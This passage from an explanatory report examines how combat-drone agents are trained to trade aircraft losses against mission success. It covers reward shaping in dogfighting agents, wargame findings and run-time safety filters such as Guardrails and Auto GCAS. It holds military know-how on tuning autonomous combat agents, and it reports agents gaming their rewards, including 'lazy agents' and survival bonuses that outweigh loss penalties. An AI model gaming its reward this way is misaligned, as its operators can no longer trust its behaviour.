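B loses one aircraft in every mission in its worst fifth, so its CVaR is 1.0, and B is the better policy by this measure. The ranking depends on the share of missions counted. In the worst tenth, A loses an average of 4.0 aircraft and B still loses 1.0, but in the worst half, A loses 0.8 and B loses 1.0. The two policies are equal at 40 percent. Whoever chooses the share is therefore making a decision about risk tolerance.

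A commander could reach the same preference by assigning different penalties to the losses. If the penalty is 10 for losing one drone but 60 for losing four together, because the pilot is left alone, the average penalty per mission is 6 for A and 5 for B. This method requires the commander to explain exactly why losing four drones together is worse than losing four separately. CVaR requires less explanation, but it ignores all outcomes outside the worst share. It is also hard to measure, since 1,000 simulated missions contain only ten cases from the worst 1 percent.

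Training an agent to keep its CVaR below a limit can make it too cautious. McCarthy and colleagues, who work on civilian problems, describe an agent in a simple maze with two routes to a goal. The short route had a lower average penalty but occasionally a very large one, while the long route had a fixed penalty within the safety limit. When the large penalty was rare enough, an existing method based on CVaR produced an agent that took neither route and never reached the goal. The researchers think the agent had explored too little and overestimated the long route's penalty. Their own method encouraged more exploration during training, and the resulting agent found the long route.

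### How wargame players spent cheap and costly drones

The most detailed public evidence on how military planners would weigh the loss of drones against mission success comes from a wargame that the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, ran in July 2023. Three teams of specialists from the Air Force and the defence industry planned air operations in a war over Taiwan in 2030, while another team played China's forces. According to Gunzinger and colleagues, the players could choose from ten hypothetical CCA designs. Expendable designs cost $2 million to $15 million each, recoverable designs $15 million to $40 million, and "non-attritable" designs more than $40 million.

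For the first two days, the three teams together asked for 562 drones. Of these, 402 were one expendable type, about the size of a cruise missile and without landing gear. One team assumed that every drone of this type in its opening wave would be used up or shot down. Gunzinger and colleagues write that expendable aircraft raised the teams' "loss tolerance" for very dangerous missions.

Mitchell Institute's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Operations* (2024) also records that, for the next two weeks, the teams moved towards the recoverable designs. This matches the pattern in the table, where accepting heavy losses is worthwhile at first and preserving aircraft becomes worthwhile later. But the players said they wanted to bring more weapons and sensors to the fight, and to spread their aircraft over more bases in case of missile attacks. The change is consistent with each surviving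 drone becoming more valuable, but it isn't direct evidence of that.

No team chose either of the designs that cost more than $40 million. The players reasoned that at such prices the Air Force should buy more F-35s instead. The teams also left two much cheaper designs unused, so price was not the only consideration. Defense One (2024) nevertheless called affordability the biggest lesson of the game, and the Air Force's own games seem to support that conclusion. According to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026), officials have said that wargaming favours larger numbers of cheaper CCAs for a war in the Pacific.

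The simple rule leaves out the benefit that losing a drone can bring. Wargame participants said the drones made China use up large numbers of missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*. If a missile fired at a drone can't be fired at a crewed fighter, the commander should subtract the missile's value from the value lost with the drone. A drone built as a decoy may have no task other than drawing fire.

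The game recorded what planners asked for but did not measure how many drones would survive or how well they would work. The 562 drones in the opening request exceed the 500 the Air Force hopes to have in service by 2032, and most were far smaller than the aircraft it is buying now. Players with only 150 large CCAs might have been much less willing to lose them. The Mitchell Institute belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, and its report argues for more Air Force funding, so its enthusiasm for CCAs calls for some caution. This is less of a concern for its findings about which drones the players preferred.

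### Objections to pricing risk

The rule is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. Browne, Harp and colleagues, Air Force officers who write as test pilots, argue in *Ready, Fire, Aim* that autonomous aircraft can't yet understand a real air battle well enough to be relied on. They say that a pilot's displays sometimes show friendly aircraft as enemies, or show aircraft where there are none. An experienced pilot can recognise that the picture is unreliable and act to reduce the risk. They also criticise analyses that assume more aircraft will bring more combat power, citing the Mitchell wargame as an example.

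Such errors could reverse the choice in the worked example. With a drone worth 10, bold flying was the better choice because its gain of 3.0 exceeded the expected loss of 2.0 from the extra danger. If the real chance of losing the drone were 45 percent instead of 30, that expected loss would rise to 3.5 and bold flying would be the wrong choice. Random errors may partly cancel out over many missions, but an enemy will try to push the errors in one direction.

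This is a strong objection to trusting an agent's estimates but a weaker one to the rule, because a human pilot deciding whether to send a drone forward needs the same probabilities. Browne and colleagues wrote before the F-22 flight of October 2026, but the simulated combat in that flight did little to resolve their doubts about perception.

One moral objection to the rule is that it puts pilots and drones on the same scale. If each drone is worth 25, caution is the better choice in the example under the rule, even though it means losing 15 more crewed fighters to save 200 drones. Many people would reject that result no matter how carefully the values were chosen.

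A commander could instead set a limit, for example that no choice made to protect a drone may add more than one percentage point to the risk of losing the fighter. The cautious option adds 1.5 points, so the drone would have to fly boldly even if it were worth 25 units. A limit may be easier to defend and check than an assigned value, but it still implies one. A commander who accepts 5.0 units of extra drone losses to cut the fighter's risk of loss by 1.5 points values the fighter and pilot at 333 units or more, not 200.

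## How training rewards make an agent aggressive or cautious

A commander's values affect a trained agent only if its developers build them into the training reward or enforce them with other software. The fullest public account of how developers chose such a reward is *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), which describes Lockheed Martin's agent, the runner-up to Falco. The paper gives the reward formulas in enough detail to work out how much reward the agent gained and lost by flying boldly.

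The contest's score counted only damage to the opponent. An untrained agent rarely points its nose at another jet, so that score alone would have given it almost nothing to learn from. The engineers therefore used a technique called reward shaping, adding points for progress towards a win and penalties for getting into danger. Experts, including a former pilot, watched playbacks, and the engineers adjusted the formulas until the flying looked right.

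### Three policies and a selector

Lockheed's agent has three policies, each able to fly a whole fight, and a selector that decides which of them is in control.

The control zone policy is trained to get behind the opponent, into a position where the opponent cannot take away its advantage. It earns points for being behind the opponent and pointing at it, and loses points when the opponent does the same to it. It also loses points for following too closely, which discourages it from overshooting.

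The aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter earned points only for pointing at the opponent, not for being behind it. Since the direction of attack didn't affect their score, they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. They were bolder than the control zone policy largely because the engineers left out a reward for getting behind the opponent.

The selector is a fourth network that picks one of the other three networks' policies ten times a second. The engineers trained it last, with the other three held fixed. The selector used the three policies in different proportions against different opponents, such as a copy of itself and an aircraft that manoeuvred at random.

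### The aggressiveness factor

Fifty times a second, each shooter earns points if it has the opponent in its sights and loses points if the opponent has it in its own. An "aggressiveness factor" sets how many. For the conservative shooter, the factor is 3 at every distance. For the aggressive shooter, when the opponent is d feet away and d is between 1,000 and 2,900, it is:

factor = 2 × ((2,900 − d) ÷ 1,900 + 1)

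This gives about 3.5 at 1,500 feet, exactly 3 at 1,950 feet and 2.4 at 2,500 feet. The aggressive shooter therefore gains more than the conservative one from close shots and less from distant ones.

The penalty for being in the opponent's sights has a matching factor. It is again 3 for the conservative shooter, while for the aggressive one, between 400 and 4,100 feet, it is:

factor = 2 × ((4,100 − d) ÷ 3,700 + 1)

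The published formula has two minus signs that cancel, which would turn the penalty into a reward, so the figures here give only the penalty's size. Both the reward and the penalty also fade out at very short and very long distances, and the points per step in the table include this fading.

| Distance | Aggressive: reward | Aggressive: penalty | Conservative: reward | Conservative: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
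| 800 ft | 0.04 | 3.8 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 1,500 ft | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,950 ft | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2,500 ft | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3,500 ft | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

The ratio of penalty to reward roughly shows how much weight each shooter puts on its own safety. For the aggressive shooter it is about 1.0 at 1,500 feet and 1.2 at 2,500 feet, and for the conservative shooter it is 1.0 at both. By this measure, the aggressive shooter puts at least as much weight on its own safety as the conservative one. It is aggressive in that it prefers closer shots, which do more damage but, according to Pope and colleagues, can leave it open to a counter-move.

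Both shooters also trained with a safety margin. The contest counted damage between 500 and 3,000 feet, but in training the reward covered a narrower range and the penalty covered a wider one. At 3,500 feet, for example, a shooter lost points for being in its opponent's sights even though the opponent was too far away to damage it.

### The price of flying low

In the contest, an aircraft that went below the hard deck at 1,000 feet lost the fight. The engineers added a penalty that begins well above it. At a height of h feet, the penalty per step is:

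penalty = 4 ÷ (1 + e^((h − 1,300) ÷ 20))

The penalty is about 0.03 at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 feet and almost 4 at 1,200 feet. Below about 1,280 feet, an agent loses more points than the conservative shooter gets for having the opponent in its sights.

The penalty therefore discourages low flight but does not prevent it. At 1,290 feet, the conservative shooter still earns a net positive reward if it has a shot, at least for that step. Only separate software, such as a safety filter, could stop it from flying lower.

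### Bold and well protected at the same time

Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions of the complete agent, each in 100 fights against each of three opponents. Some fights began with the agent at an advantage, some at a disadvantage and some with neither side ahead. The version that they entered in the final had these results:

| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the complete agent | 64 | 15 | 21 |
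| Conservative shooter alone | 62 | 26 | 12 |
| Aggressive shooter alone | 65 | 16 | 19 |

The conservative shooter was the hardest of the three to beat. On its own, it did better against the agent's more aggressive versions than against the more defensive ones, while the aggressive shooter did slightly better against the more defensive ones. How well a given level of aggressiveness works therefore depends partly on the opponent.

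Pope and colleagues describe the version they entered as among the most aggressive, based on its wins by gunfire, and also among the most defensive, based on its few losses. Over all 300 fights, it had the most wins by gunfire of any version (183) and the fewest losses (57). The first version had 149 wins by gunfire and 105 losses. The engineers improved both boldness and self-protection, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale.

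Wins by gunfire are an imperfect measure of aggression because they show how often an attack succeeded, not how much risk the agent took. A skilful agent can win often this way without being especially bold. The results are good evidence that an agent can become more dangerous to its opponent without putting itself in more danger, but they are weaker evidence about its risk tolerance.

One version had a selector that trained without the penalties for flying low and for pointing away from the opponent. It won 150 fights and lost 59. Two later versions used the same three policies and both penalties. One won 179 and lost 60, and the other won 184 and lost 58. Leaving out the penalties apparently turned wins into draws and left the number of losses almost unchanged. The later versions also trained from a different mix of starting positions, which may explain part of the difference. All three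 policies still had their own altitude penalties.

### Why the agent broke off its attacks in the final

Lockheed's agent won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, taking aggressive shots from head-on and the side. Against Falco, it usually did not survive the first head-on exchange. It hit Falco slightly more often than Falco hit it, but from farther away, so each hit did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, it seemed to stop attacking and look for a better position for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking.

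Pope and colleagues suspect that this caution came from their training set-up. They had made both aircraft ten times as hard to destroy so that the shooters would get more practice at firing and being fired at. A first exchange seldom ended a fight in training, so a good position afterwards was worth more than it would be in the contest. The agent also had no information about its opponent's damage, which they think taught it to give away fights it had nearly won.

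The formulas suggest another cause, which Pope and colleagues do not discuss. The selector's reward for aiming at the opponent and its penalty for being aimed at both have a factor of 5, but as the aircraft get closer, the reward fades much sooner than the penalty. At 800 feet, the selector gains 0.09 points for having the opponent in its sights and loses 5 for being in the opponent's. This fits the distance at which the agent broke off. Finding out which cause mattered most would require retraining the agent with one feature changed at a time.

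Pope and colleagues argue that their agent could make a trustworthy wingman where self-preservation matters most and head-on attacks are not feasible. They may be right, but they did not set out to build a more cautious agent than Falco. If their explanation is correct, much of their agent's caution was a side effect of a measure meant to speed up training.

### Weighing victory, advantage and threat

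More recent designs set the balance in different ways. Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, simulate long-range fights between two pairs of aircraft and add up three terms:

reward = 0.3 × result + 0.4 × advantage + 0.3 × threat

The result reward is +1,000 for a victory and −1,000 for a defeat, given once at the end. The advantage reward is given at every step and grows, to at most 1, as the aircraft turns towards the nearest enemy and gets closer to it. The threat reward is zero unless a missile is approaching, and it falls towards −1 as the missile gets nearer.

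A victory is worth 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 points, while a step of perfect advantage is worth only 0.4, even though advantage has the largest weight. An aircraft would need 750 perfect steps to earn as much as one victory, and it would take 1,000 steps at the worst possible threat to cancel that victory out. Li and colleagues chose the weights empirically and used the same ones in every experiment, so their results can't show whether a higher weight on threat would make the agents more cautious.

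The formula also has no term for losing an aircraft. A pair that destroys both enemies gets the full 1,000 points even if it loses one of its own aircraft. Apart from the penalty for being near a missile, the formula encourages survival only when it helps the agents win.

### Separate policies for attack and defence

*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several policies, much as Lockheed did. One policy engages, meaning it gets into a good position behind the enemy. Another attacks, and a third defends by increasing its distance from the enemy. A "commander", also a trained network, chooses which policy each aircraft uses.

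All three policies lose 5 points if their aircraft crashes, leaves the permitted area or is shot down. The attack policy gains between 1 and 10 points for destroying an enemy, with the most for an attack from behind, so the same formula can make it bold in some positions and cautious in others. Without the small points for each step, its self-preservation weight is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 for the highest-scoring kill and 5 ÷ 1 = 5 for the lowest-scoring. By the arithmetic used earlier for Falco's head-on passes, it should attack from behind when its chance of winning is above 33 percent, but from the least favourable angle only when that chance is above 83 percent.

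Keeping the policies separate makes an agent's behaviour easier to inspect, because engineers can count how often the commander chooses each one. In three-against-three fights, the commander chose to attack 76 percent of the time and to defend 4 percent. The counts don't show whether each choice was sensible, and Selmonaj and colleagues leave it to later work to examine when the commander makes each choice.

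### Survival rewards that led to more losses

Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether rewarding an agent for staying safe makes it safer, using a simpler simulation in which all the aircraft fly at one altitude. Their escape policy originally had only penalties: 2 points for being destroyed, 2 for destroying a friendly aircraft and 5 for leaving the map. They then added 0.1 points for every step spent more than 13 kilometres from the enemy and subtracted 0.1 for every step within 6 kilometres. In another version, an aircraft also had to fly fast to earn the bonus.

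Both additions made the agents survive for less time in training. In later tests the agents also lost more often, especially those rewarded for speed. The researchers attribute this to agents being able to collect enough bonus points to outweigh the penalty for being destroyed. Twenty steps at a safe distance earn 2 points, which equals that penalty, and a fight could last 300 steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because a destroyed aircraft also stops earning the bonus. In replays, the aircraft rewarded for speed flew off the map more often because they were faster, which is a more direct cause of their results.

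In the group's later paper, the defend policy earns points when distance increases and loses them when it decreases. An aircraft that flies away and comes back ends up with roughly zero points from this, so it can't build up a large bonus just by staying far away. The group did not compare the two methods directly.

Selmonaj and colleagues also tried to reduce friendly fire. Agents using their fight policy already lost 2 points for destroying a friendly aircraft, and the researchers added a 2-point penalty for the aircraft that was hit. Friendly fire became less common, but the agents grew more cautious and noticeably more fights ended in a draw. The researchers kept the original reward and concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire could improve combat performance.

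That conclusion makes sense only if every aircraft is a drone and wins are all that matters. If a friendly aircraft were a crewed F-22, harming a teammate would carry far more weight, and the extra draws might be well worth accepting.

In a third experiment, each agent received half of its teammate's points as well as its own. This reward gave the worst results of those compared for the fight policy. The more agile type of aircraft, which carried rockets, did better in training than before, but the other type did worse. The researchers think this weaker type may have become "lazy agents", which collect points for their teammates' work. A pilot might see such an agent as timid, although its reward contained no extra penalty for danger.

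### Learning the range of outcomes

All the air-combat agents described so far learned to maximise an average score. In distributional reinforcement learning, the network estimates the range of results each action could produce, from worst to best, rather than only their average. A separate formula then sets how much weight each result gets.

In an invented example, an agent estimates five equally likely results for each of two actions. The cautious action gives 5 points every time. The bold one gives −6, 9, 9, 9 and 9, an average of 6. A common way to compare them is:

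score = average − λ × variance

The variance measures how widely the results are spread, and λ sets how strongly the agent should avoid that spread. The variance is 0 for the cautious action and 36 for the bold one. With λ at 0, the bold action scores 6 and the cautious action scores 5, so the agent chooses the bold one. With λ at 0.1, the bold action's score falls to 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, so the agent chooses the cautious action. The choice changes once λ passes about 0.03, even though the estimates and the reward stay the same.

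*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) applies this method to a simulated spacecraft that chooses which satellites to inspect. Some inspections offered extra points but had a 15 percent chance of failing and losing 8 points. As λ rose from 0 to 0.3, the share of missions that ended with a negative score fell from 12.9 to 7.5 percent, and the average score fell from 8.96 to 6.66. An operator could use these figures to decide how much performance to give up for a lower chance of a bad mission.

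However, Abdin trained a separate agent for each value of λ, so the study does not show that an operator could adjust a trained agent's caution during a mission. Measuring risk by variance also counts unusually good results as risk, just like unusually bad ones. This did little harm in Abdin's problem, where negative scores came only from failed inspections.

Conditional value at risk avoids this problem because it depends only on the worst cases. Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, combined it with distributional learning for a simulated wheeled robot. The robot reached its goal more often and collided less often than it did with methods that ignored risk. Enwerem and colleagues argue that safety penalties written into the ordinary reward are hard to tune, especially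 when an agent faces several kinds of risk, though their method still needs someone to choose a risk weight.

The spacecraft and the robot had no opponents, so neither study shows that the method works in air combat. A fighter agent would learn to estimate the range of possible outcomes from the opponents it met in training. If a real opponent behaved differently, the worst cases could be much worse than the agent had estimated.

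### Why the effect of a weight has to be measured

In the introduction's example, a half-point penalty for losing the aircraft gave a self-preservation weight of 0.5, because the formula scored each success and each loss once. Most of the rewards in this section also add or subtract points at every step, so their total effect depends on how long a situation lasts. Lockheed's shooters have no penalty for being shot down. The conservative one loses 3 points for every fiftieth of a second it spends in the opponent's sights, or 150 points a second, and that penalty can't be converted into an acceptable chance of losing the aircraft.

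Training also counts later points for less than immediate ones. Lockheed's engineers multiplied points by 0.99 for each step of delay. At 50 steps a second, a penalty five seconds away counts for about 8 percent of its full value (0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). For the selector, which takes ten steps a second, the same penalty counts for about 60 percent. A policy can therefore appear to accept a danger because its training gave little weight to anything so far ahead.

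Agents trained with identical rewards can still behave differently. In the October 2025 paper, Selmonaj and colleagues trained their commander with two different learning algorithms. In three-against-three fights, one version chose the attack policy 76 percent of the time and the other 56 percent. The version that attacked more often lost 7 percent of its fights, compared with 9 percent for the other.

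The same change to a reward can also have opposite effects. In their earlier study, Selmonaj and colleagues gave the commander an extra 0.1 points for attacking from a good position or escaping from a bad one. The share of orders to fight rose from 82 to 87 percent when the commander observed two opponents for each aircraft, but fell from 91 to 85 percent when it observed three.

The labels "aggressive" and "conservative" can be misleading. Lockheed tested two early versions of its agent that differed only in which shooter they used alongside the control zone policy. In 300 fights, the version with the aggressive shooter had 136 wins, 73 losses and 91 draws. The version with the conservative shooter had more wins (159), more losses (92) and fewer draws (49). Pope and colleagues tested only one agent of each kind, and another round of training might have given a different result.

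Results like these can be converted into a self-preservation weight, which is how bad a commander considers losing an aircraft compared with missing a win. The version with the conservative shooter had 23 more wins and 19 more losses, so a commander should prefer it if that weight is below about 1.2 (23 ÷ 19). But this threshold depends heavily on the opponents. Against the first version of the agent, it won 13 more fights and lost 6 fewer, so it is the better choice however bad losing an aircraft is. Against the aggressive shooter, it won one fewer and lost 14 more, so no commander should prefer it.

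## Safety filters and automatic collision avoidance

A safety filter, also called run-time assurance, is separate software between the agent and the flight controls. It changes or replaces any command that would break a fixed limit, so it can rule out low flight, which a training penalty like Lockheed's can only discourage.

Filters suit trained agents because nobody can inspect a large neural network and prove that it will never dive into the ground. Engineers only have to show that the filter, a much simpler program, would stop the dive.

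### From a limit to a command

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe Guardrails, a filter that they tested on the X-62A. Engineers first turn each limit into a safety function, a number that is positive inside the limit, zero on it and negative beyond it. For an altitude floor, the function is:

h = altitude − floor

An aircraft at 3,000 feet with a floor at 1,000 feet has an h of 2,000. For a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft may not cross, h depends on how soon the aircraft would reach it. If there are several limits, Guardrails uses the smallest h.

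An aircraft with a positive h can still be unsafe. A jet in a steep dive 50 feet above the floor will go through it whatever command it receives. Guardrails therefore requires a backup manoeuvre that returns the aircraft to safe flight. On the X-62A this was a level turn through 180 degrees, in whichever direction was shorter. Turning takes the jet away from a boundary ahead, and staying level keeps it between the floor and the ceiling.

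The software then forecasts the lowest value h would reach if the backup manoeuvre began now, and checks that the aircraft would complete the turn. Suppose the aircraft at 3,000 feet would sink 1,200 feet before levelling off. Its h would fall from 2,000 to 800, so its forecast margin, m, is 800 feet. The backup can still keep the aircraft safe as long as m is positive, but it has to start at once when m reaches zero.

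Guardrails doesn't wait until then and switch. It blends the two commands, using a number λ that runs from 0 (the pilot's command passes unchanged) to 1 (the backup takes over):

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e^(−β × m) when m is positive, and 1 otherwise

Engineers choose β, which sets how close to the limit the filter starts to act. The table uses an invented β of 0.01 per foot. The pilot commands 0.5 g to push the nose down, and the backup manoeuvre requires 2 g.

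| Forecast margin | λ | Command sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 0.007 | 0.51 g |
| 300 ft | 0.05 | 0.57 g |
| 100 ft | 0.37 | 1.05 g |
| 0 ft | 1 | 2 g |

At 500 feet the pilot would notice nothing. At 100 feet the blended command is close to 1 g, roughly enough to keep the descent from getting steeper. With β at 0.05, the pilot would still have almost full control at 100 feet, and the filter would take over much more abruptly after that.

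The theory behind Guardrails is that of control barrier functions. A safety function qualifies as one if, from every safe state, some command can stop the margin from shrinking too fast. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, set out the rule, which in its simplest form is:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

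With α at 0.25 per second, an aircraft 400 feet above the floor may descend at up to 100 feet per second. At 100 feet above the floor it may descend at up to 25 feet per second, and on the floor it may not descend at all. Such a filter picks the permitted command closest to the agent's request. Finding a function that works for a real aircraft is difficult because its ability to turn and climb is limited. Guardrails avoids much of this difficulty by relying on a backup manoeuvre that engineers already know the aircraft can fly.

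### Guardrails on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails with the Air Force Test Pilot School between 9 and 20 September 2024. In five flights they completed all 14 test points, in which a pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position.

For the g-force test, the engineers set limits of 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to command much more than 4 g. The measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the filter's model of the jet's controls is simpler than their actual response.

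In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then to descend through a floor at 18,700 feet, but the jet stayed between them. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and λ fell quickly to zero when the pilot turned back from the ceiling. The floor was far above the real ground, so a failure would have been harmless.

The pilot then flew straight at a geofence. Guardrails turned the jet to fly along the boundary and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll across. The last tests combined all three kinds of limit. In one, the pilot tried several times over ten minutes to break them. In another, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle takes about 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit.

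All the commands that Guardrails filtered in these flights came from a human pilot, not an AI agent. Guardrails does the same calculation for either source, and a test pilot trying to break a limit tests it hard. But an agent can change its command many times a second and may try combinations that no pilot would. It may also fly badly while the filter is active, because the aircraft no longer responds as it did in the agent's training. Only flights with an agent in control can show how much these differences matter.

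Singletary and colleagues describe several weaknesses in their method. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the jet bobbed gently up and down as control passed back and forth. A sharper blend would have reduced this, but they did not want to take more control from the pilot. The guardrails also activated relatively far above the floor, and in some tests the jet lost speed rapidly. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft that flies upright and meets no wind. They leave avoiding other aircraft for future work.

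Some of these compromises are there to avoid jolting a pilot on board. A CCA carries no pilot, so engineers could choose a sharper blend and a harder backup turn, up to the airframe's limits. The filter could then wait longer before acting.

### What an extra second of margin costs

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 300 feet per second and needs 1,200 feet to recover above a 1,000-foot floor. The override must begin by 2,200 feet. An engineer who doesn't fully trust the altitude reading or the forecast might add a margin, and each second of margin removes 300 feet of usable altitude. If a harder recovery needed only 600 feet, the override could wait until 1,600 feet with the same protection.

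A larger margin prevents more crashes, but it also interrupts more flights that would have ended safely. The invented figures below are for 10,000 low passes.

| Extra margin | Override begins at | Crashes | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,200 ft | 5 | 20 |
| 1 second | 2,500 ft | 2 | 150 |
| 2 seconds | 2,800 ft | 1 | 600 |

The first extra second saves three aircraft and adds 130 needless interventions. If each of these makes a mission fail, the extra second is worthwhile only if losing an aircraft is at least as bad as 43 failed missions (130 ÷ 3). On the same assumption, the next second saves one aircraft but makes 450 missions fail. An air force might accept both trade-offs for a jet with a pilot inside. For a drone with a self-preservation weight of 0.5, neither is close to worthwhile unless the drone might hit someone on the ground.

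A safety margin is a choice about how much risk to accept, even when a specification lists it as an ordinary engineering figure. For example, a filter copied from a crewed fighter would make a drone fly as cautiously as if it had a person aboard.

### How test pilots set the timing of Auto GCAS

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the best-documented attempt to match an automatic intervention to pilots' judgement. It compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

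The US Air Force estimated that 75 percent of F-16 deaths and 26 percent of F-16 losses happened because pilots flew working aircraft into the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Some of these pilots were disoriented, and others had passed out under high g-forces. Warnings had not solved the problem, because unconscious pilots can't respond to them and other pilots learn to ignore them when false alarms are frequent.

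Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the three principles that guided the design, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

Avoiding the ground comes last among Auto GCAS's priorities because the system protects nobody if pilots switch it off. A nuisance activation, one that the pilot judges unnecessary, takes up only a few seconds, but it may lead the pilot to turn the system off.

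To find out what pilots would consider a nuisance, the developers had them fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated how anxious they had been at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. These flights established the earliest acceptable moment for an automatic recovery. The latest possible moment is when the hardest recovery the aircraft can fly would just clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues call the time between the two the "nuisance budget".

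Auto GCAS has to act after intervention becomes acceptable but while it can still prevent a crash. In a hypothetical window of 1.5 seconds, a jet descending at 300 feet per second would drop 450 feet.

Earlier systems were triggered by height above the ground instead of time to impact. A jet 500 feet up has five seconds left if it is descending at 100 feet per second, but only one second at 500 feet per second. A fixed trigger height would therefore annoy the pilot by acting too early in the first case and could act too late in the second.

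The tests also showed that pilots wanted an aggressive recovery, because a gentle one has to start earlier. When the pilots flew the recovery themselves, they left more room if visibility was poor, the air was rough or the jet's attitude was changing quickly. The same timing rule worked for different aircraft, because the calculation of each aircraft's hardest recovery already includes its performance.

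These principles need some changes for a CCA. "Harm" in the first one refers to the pilot and the aircraft, but the people at risk from a drone are in other aircraft or on the ground. A sensible order might be to protect people first, then avoid impeding the mission, then save the drone. Under this order, the mission would take priority over avoiding a crash into an empty hillside, but not over avoiding a crash into a village.

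### Saves, failures and the 98 percent figure

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* traces the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System back through nearly three decades of research. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one set of flight tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. The system entered service on F-16s in 2014 and on F-35s in 2019.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the present total may be higher.

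A "save" is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, but in some cases there is little doubt. In May 2016 a pilot from an allied nation lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and Auto GCAS rolled his F-16 upright before it could crash, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A crash in 2001 killed Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and Judson Brohmer, a photographer, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Their jet did not have Auto GCAS, and the commander of George's old squadron said the system could have saved them.

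The system's failures are much harder to assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2016 that testers were still fixing problems found in service, but it didn't describe the problems. The laboratory gives a count of saves but no count of crashes that the system should have prevented and didn't.

The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these accidents, but Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design aim based on past accidents. Eleven saves are too few to confirm that rate. A system that worked only 85 percent of the time would still have about a one-in-six chance of succeeding in all of its first 11 emergencies (0.85¹¹ ≈ 0.17).

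Engineers are now trying to bring the technology to small civilian aircraft, where the same conflict between safety and nuisance arises. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few nuisance activations in a trial of 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours, with some flights only 500 feet above the ground. Even if there had been no nuisance activations, a trial of that length could not rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate of about one every 20 hours.

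### What made pilots trust it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, for 20 minutes to an hour each, and looked for common themes in the transcripts. The biggest reason the pilots trusted Auto GCAS was its lack of false alarms. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen in tests, and the way it pulled up, which matched their own training.

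The pilots liked being able to anticipate an activation. Two chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other as the jet approaches a possible crash and meet when the system is about to act, so pilots can tell what the software is about to do without knowing how it works.

Lyons compared Auto GCAS with the cartoon paper clip that once offered help on office computers. People disliked the paper clip because it "had zero shared intent with its users", he says in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust*. Auto GCAS was built to avoid hitting the ground, which is also what the pilot wants. A CCA's design may not match a pilot's wishes so easily when it comes to how close to fly to a threat.

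The fifteen test pilots interviewed knew Auto GCAS well and were not typical of pilots in the squadrons that use it. The study reports themes but not how many pilots raised each one. Some of the researchers worked for the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, which had helped develop Auto GCAS. The findings are more useful for explaining why pilots accepted the system than for estimating how many did.

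*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with Air Force F-16 pilots from the first year of a longer study. Lyons says in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* that the study's purpose was to find what undermines "trust calibration". Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability, so a pilot can trust a system too much as well as too little.

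Lyons and colleagues worried that a pilot who believes Auto GCAS will always step in may fly more aggressively, and might use the chevrons to judge how much closer to the ground the aircraft can go. Flying this way would use up the safety the system was meant to add. They raised this as a possibility and did not report that pilots had done it.

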